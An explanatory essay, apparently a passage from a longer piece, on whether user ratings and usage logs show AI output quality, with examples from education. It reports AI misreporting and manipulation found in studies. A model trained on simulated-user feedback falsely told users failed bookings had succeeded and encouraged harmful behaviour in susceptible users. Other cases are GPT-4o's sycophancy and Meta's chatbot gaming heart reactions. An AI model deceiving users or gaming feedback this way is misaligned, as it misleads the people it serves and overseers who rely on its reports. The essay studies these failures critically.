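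*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI. One had no special instructions, and the other three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree even when the user was wrong. A simulated user then argued repeatedly for a wrong answer with each version. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

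Next, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The conversations were about equally long, at 3.57 and 3.38 exchanges. A usage log would not have shown that people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, and their ratings would have counted against it even though it was the most reliable under pressure.

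This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from separate tests with factual questions, whereas the participants were discussing matters of opinion. They may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement rather than the fact that it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the two effects.

It isn't clear that the accuracy-first version was more useful for everyday work either. Another 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The emails were easy and an AI graded them, so harder work might have shown a difference. For this task, though, a version with low ratings would not have been much more useful than the others.

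More flattering answers don't always get higher ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated neutral or mildly supportive answers above both critical and openly flattering ones. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version of the AI and the two agreeable ones. This is likely because the ordinary version was already agreeable. It sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral.

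### Training on users' ratings

A bias in ratings does more damage when a developer trains a model on them, because training makes the model produce more of whatever earns a good rating. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

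AI developers call a rating or a thumbs-up explicit feedback. They call feedback implicit when they infer it from behaviour, such as copying an answer, asking again or returning the next day. Some papers, however, call an emoji reaction implicit even though the user is expressing an opinion.

The best-known failure involving explicit feedback was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

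OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. These tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

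The evidence doesn't show that the thumbs ratings alone were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided within days that the release had gone wrong. The episode is stronger evidence against letting good ratings and usage data overrule expert concerns than against collecting such data.

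In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it wouldn't necessarily help with learning, because a student can be satisfied with a homework chatbot all year and find out only in the exam that they haven't learned the material. OpenAI's later promise to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good, seems more useful.

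*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed figures from Meta on the effects of training on user reactions. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart emoji from users, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. Users attach a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so the rate rose from roughly 10 per 10,000 messages to 13, but the helpfulness and safety scores fell. The model became more "positive and bubbly", and with too much weight on hearts it could repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use hearts to end a conversation on a friendly note, so these lines were an easy way to get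 more of them.

The prediction model also tended to penalise answers that rightly refused a request, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Such a model would probably also penalise a tutor that withholds the answer so that the student has to think.

Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. If 50% of users normally stay, 52% of those with the higher share would. People who already liked chatbots may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

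The worst results come from simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. In one task, the assistant tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

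In another task, users asked for support with harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were likely to reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average quality would hardly change in such a case, so an average rating would not reveal the problem.

Simulated users may be much easier to fool than real ones, and Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected trouble. Still, the booking task resembles a common situation for students. Someone who can't tell that an explanation is wrong will rate it on other grounds, so training a model on those ratings doesn't reward it for getting the explanation right. Adding ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's results on safety tests, which made it look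 safer than it was.

### Training on what users do next

Implicit feedback could avoid some of these problems, because a user who writes "that's not what I asked" is trying to get a better answer and has no reason to be polite. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on such messages without ratings. After the user replies, the model recalculates how likely each word of its original answer would have been if the reply had been part of its input. Training then reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. If a user asks for only yes or no and complains about getting a whole sentence, the extra words become less likely next time.

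Researchers disagree about how well this sort of feedback works in general. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used follow-up messages from two large collections of chatbot conversations to train models. The content of the messages improved results on a test with short questions, but not on one with longer and more complex questions.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that disappointing results of this kind are largely due to the AI judges that researchers use to compare answers. They asked a larger and a smaller model to improve answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

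When only the version written with the complaint resolved the problem, an AI judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who trusted the judge would conclude that the users' complaints were of little use, even though the complaints had pointed to faults that the AI couldn't find by itself.

The figures from real conversations are uncertain because an AI also decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and its agreement with a human check was poor (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even a resolved complaint doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the user may be mistaken. Agreement was much better (0.81) in a second experiment, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers. Feedback helped there too, raising the larger model's success from 86.3% to 95.6%. But an AI that knew about each error wrote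 that feedback, making it more accurate than most students' comments would be.

A bigger obstacle in education is that students may not complain. The French students rarely did, so their follow-up messages would provide no training signal about most of the vague answers they got. Treating silence as approval would reinforce those answers.

### The case for ratings and usage data

Ratings and usage data still have the advantage of coming from the people the system is supposed to serve. Han and colleagues point out that the paid reviewers whose judgements usually guide training follow written guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Students' complaints can also show where experts are wrong, as they did with the programming hints.

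Detecting a difference in quality can also take fewer ratings than usage records, which makes up for some of the ratings' inaccuracy. In the invented example, where users approve 65% of good output and 55% of bad, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 370 ratings for good output and as many for bad. With usage records, where the difference is one percentage point, it would take about 24,000 of each. If the users who gave ratings were typical, ratings would therefore require fewer outputs overall as long as users rated more than about 1.5% of what they saw.

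More data reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove bias. If users consistently rate flattering answers higher, even a million ratings will overstate the quality of those answers. Whether easily collected ratings are good enough therefore depends mostly on whether users make independent mistakes or all make the same one.

The best argument for relying on behaviour is that a student who rewrites a paragraph, pays for a subscription or comes back every week has given up time or money, so the behaviour may be more sincere than a click on a heart. This is a good argument when using the output takes more time or money than turning it down. In the French study, using a suggestion was easier, and the students who went to some trouble were those who turned one down.

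The French figures fit this idea. Students were 1.6 times as likely to turn down a prompt if they had rated it poor rather than good, but only 1.12 times as likely to use a prompt if they had rated it good rather than poor. Turning a prompt down was therefore better evidence of a student's opinion than using it, but it was still weak evidence of the prompt's quality, because students judged quality barely better than chance.

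### Choosing a measure

A school or developer can measure how much weight ratings deserve. Experts could review a few hundred outputs chosen at random from those that users rated good and from those they rated poor. Adjusting the results for how common each rating is shows how often these users approve of good and bad output. If they approve of both about equally often, ratings should have almost no weight in judging correctness, however many there are. If they approve of good output much more often, the school or developer can use ratings for much of the routine checking, and experts can concentrate on the output that users disliked.

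The sample that experts review should include output that students liked. Otherwise the experts will never see the confidently stated mistakes that students approved of, which are the most likely to do harm.

In training, it is sensible to keep at least one measure out of the reward, because a model can learn to raise any score it is trained on without getting better. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, but they had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts. The prediction could become much less reliable once a model had learned to exploit it. For an AI tutor, a later test that students take without AI is probably the best measure to hold back, since it is slow and expensive to use as a reward anyway.

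Most disagreements between measures are easier to settle once it is clear which question each one answers:

| Question | Best measure | What it misses | What to pair it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Is it correct?** | Expert marking, an answer key or running the code | Whether it deals with the student's actual problem | Students' answers to "Did this address the problem you were stuck on?" |
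| **Is it wanted?** | Ratings of each suggestion, and choices between two that are equally easy to use | Errors students can't see, and the appeal of flattery | A check of correctness on a random sample, including output students liked |
| **Does it teach?** | A later test without AI, with students randomly assigned to have the tool or not | Which part of the tool helped, and whether students will use it by choice | Logs of how students used the tool |
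| **Will it be used?** | Logs from the tool as students will normally see it, with its usual defaults | Whether students think it is good, and whether they are right | A rating of the same suggestion, and a version with a different default |
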